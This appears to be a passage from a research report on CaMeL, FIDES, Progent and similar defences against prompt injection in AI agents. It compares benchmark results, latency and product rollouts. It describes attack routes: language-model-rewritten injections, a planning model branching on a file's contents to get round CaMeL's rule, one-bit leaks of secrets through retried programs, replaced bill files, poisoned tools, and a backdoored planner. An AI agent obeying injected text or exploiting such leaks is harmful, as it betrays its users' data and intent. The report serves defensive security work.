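*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. A Microsoft paper is less generous. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss of completed tasks in the original evaluations of CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, at up to 30%. Later tests found larger losses. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran 57 of the tasks, leaving out office work. Adding up their results for each setting gives these totals:

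| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 (70%) | 23 (40%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51 (89%) | 22 (39%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 (63%) | 16 (28%) |

The loss depends heavily on the kind of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 11 of the 20 travel tasks with or without CaMeL, but the number of messaging tasks it completed fell from 20 of 21 to 5 with CaMeL. Many messaging tasks require moving information from one place to another, such as inviting a colleague using the email address on her website, which is the kind of action most suspect under CaMeL.

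CaMeL resisted rewritten attacks much better than PIGuard, a filter for malicious text. Ma and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only feedback on whether the attack had worked. This raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Against CaMeL, no attack worked in banking or messaging tasks on any of the five models. In travel tasks, the success rate reached about 5% on one model.

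Some of those travel successes may not be real attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the agent only quoted a hotel review word for word, but AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted this as obeying the review.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL's banking tasks with and without its policy checks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. Across two models, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 with them on. Separating CaMeL's two internal models therefore stopped more than 99% of these attacks without the policy checks, which cut the number of completed GPT-5.2 runs by nearly half.

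The benchmark makes the policies look less useful than they are. In about two-thirds of the banking combinations, the attack needs a step that the program would never contain, so it fails even without the policies. An attacker who had read about CaMeL would concentrate on changing a recipient or an amount, which only the policies can catch.

CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with a Gemini model, up from 11 without a defence, and 105 seconds with a Llama model, up from 14. *ToolFence* (2026) found a similar increase with Qwen3-max, from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds, and attributed it to repeated rounds of writing and running programs. The slowdown may be smaller for the median task, for which *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as without a defence.

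The planning model must write even more if the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the program must cover whatever might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports tests in which the model's output grew from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000.

Most of these measurements come from researchers with competing defences, who had some freedom in how they set CaMeL up. *SecureClaw* (2026), for example, had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run all of AgentDojo. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the researchers' own system completed 59. But CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, a result the researchers had no reason to exaggerate because they were presenting a competing system.

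### Writing the policies

Someone has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data, a burden Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Tallam and Miller expect it to get worse in large organisations, where hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated or contradictory rules. They suggest keeping common rules, such as sharing only within the company, in one place for every tool to use.

To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway for MCP tools, a developer must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests deriving simple policies from MCP's tool annotations, which saves work but relies on the publisher to annotate tools honestly.

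The company's assistant has few tools, so its policies would be manageable. The mail tool matters most, and a rule based on who can read a document could use the document store's existing permissions.

### Tired users

Overly strict policies produce many approval requests, and even experts make mistakes when tired. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

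Kolluri and colleagues reply that many agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, so labels can reduce the number of requests. They counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked every time needed about 48. Adding labels and policies cut this to 32 with no loss of completed tasks, and FIDES needed 19. Their own agent, Prudentia, which also has access to the policies when it plans, needed slightly fewer.

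Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. For an email with ten tasks, it asks once instead of ten times. However, that one approval matters much more, because if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user doesn't notice, the agent will also trust that task.

### Following instructions found in data

Some requests require the agent to follow instructions in a document. One AgentDojo task, for example, asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. CaMeL's planning model can't write the steps for this task because it isn't allowed to read the list.

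In the tests by Garby and colleagues, the planning model sometimes got around this. When asked to follow the instructions in a file, it wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and chose among them based on the file's contents. The program met CaMeL's rule about existing branches, but it gave the file's author almost as much control as an ordinary agent would. This let an attack through when the policy checks were off.

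Garby and colleagues built an agent that lets the planning model mark some data as acceptable before seeing any of it. The agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this, because a real bill and a false one arrive in the same file. A company using the agent would need a separate check, such as a list of approved payees.

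### Information that leaks indirectly

An agent can reveal a secret without sending the secret itself. Suppose a program sets a public value, "rich", to yes, then changes it to no if an account balance is low. CaMeL labels "rich" as secret only if the program makes that change. If the balance is high, "rich" stays public, and a later step can send an email because "rich" is still yes. Anyone who receives that email learns that the balance is high.

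Garby and colleagues found this weakness and a related one in the way CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and the interpreter doesn't track what passes from one attempt to the next. With enough attempts, someone could recover the whole secret. Tallam and Miller add that the number of times a loop runs, or how long a step takes, can also reveal information.

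An attacker can't easily exploit these leaks, because the planning model writes the program without reading the attacker's text. But the leaks are still a reason to be careful with the word "guarantee". CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its labels catch every flow of information. Garby and colleagues provide a computer-checked proof for their own system, but it doesn't cover information leaked by whether a program finishes.

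### Permissions for each tool

A company can get part of CaMeL's protection without a second model or data labels by restricting what each tool can do, for example with narrow OAuth scopes. These restrictions apply no matter what the model has read.

However, they can't account for where a value came from. If the mail tool may write only to colleagues, it can't send the report to Bob at an outside firm, even if the employee typed in his address. But an injected instruction could still make it send the report to the wrong colleague.

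Progent, a research system, makes permissions more flexible by deriving them from each request. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, it lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by at most 7 percentage points, far less than CaMeL did. But rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. Narrow permissions are hard to set in advance when the steps of a task only become clear along the way. With any system that enforces least privilege, a company has to either accept some blocked tasks or spend time granting exceptions.

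ToolFence, which checks each call against a plan and uses a model to review only the exceptions, took 1.6 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 13 times for CaMeL. That difference may determine which system to choose for an assistant that answers questions while employees wait.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

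- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

The company's assistant has all three, since it reads suppliers' contracts, opens internal documents and sends email. The company could remove one by limiting email to trusted recipients, which would suit an assistant that mostly writes to the legal team. Letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders would be riskier, because a trusted sender such as Bob may paste in text from somebody else.

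The Rule of Two and CaMeL handle the request about Bob's message in much the same way, and under both the employee has to approve the unfamiliar address. They differ if the employee types an outside address for the report and also asks for a summary of Bob's message. CaMeL can trace the address to the employee and send the report without asking for approval. Under the Rule of Two, a person must approve the email because the agent has read untrusted text in that session. The employee can avoid this by making the two requests in separate sessions.

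Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it can fail if a user approves a warning without thinking. The rule also does not cover less severe harm, such as false information in an answer. Its advantage is that a company can apply it in an afternoon with a list of its agents and their tools.

### Products in 2026

Microsoft has moved furthest towards selling this kind of protection. In May 2026 it added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced FIDES as a planner that tracks labels and enforces policies much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model read untrusted text when a task requires it, but then restricts what the agent may do for the rest of the session.

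Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its results as trusted and public. This oversight removes the protection without causing an error. Microsoft is considering the opposite default.

GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support, though not yet for all tools. GitHub's MCP server can label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. However, an attacker with a stolen GitHub token can write to a private repository too, and that content would be labeled as trusted.

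Google's Chrome uses less of the design. Its planning model reads web pages directly, and a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks what the planning model proposes. Google says the critic was partly inspired by CaMeL and promotes it to businesses as a protection for Chrome's automatic browsing. The critic may stop many attacks, but it is also a language model and can make mistakes. Willison argues that such defences are inadequate even if they catch 99% of attacks, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

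### What the company still has to trust

Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, planning model and tools are trustworthy. For the company's assistant, that assumption leaves all three unchecked.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover the tools' own code, which can do anything its account permits. If the company had installed postmark-mcp, the interpreter would have approved an email to the legal team, and the tool would then have sent a copy to the tool's author. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned tool descriptions, because the planning model reads them. The planning model can follow the plugin's instructions only if it reads them, and then the company has to trust them too.

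A backdoor in the planning model could make it write a harmful program in response to a harmless request. The policies would still apply to every call in that program, so they could stop it from emailing a password to a stranger if someone had written a suitable rule. The user's request may also contain untrusted text, because an employee may paste in something from an outside source. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for this reason, though screening can miss things.

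The interpreter has to be correct too. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted untrusted text into longer text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. A mistake like that could cause a well-written policy to accept a false address.

Other software must also be unable to bypass the interpreter. If the serving library runs under the same account as the interpreter and can reach the mail tool directly, malicious code in the library can send email without any policy check. The company would have to run the interpreter under a separate account and make the mail tool accept calls only from the interpreter.
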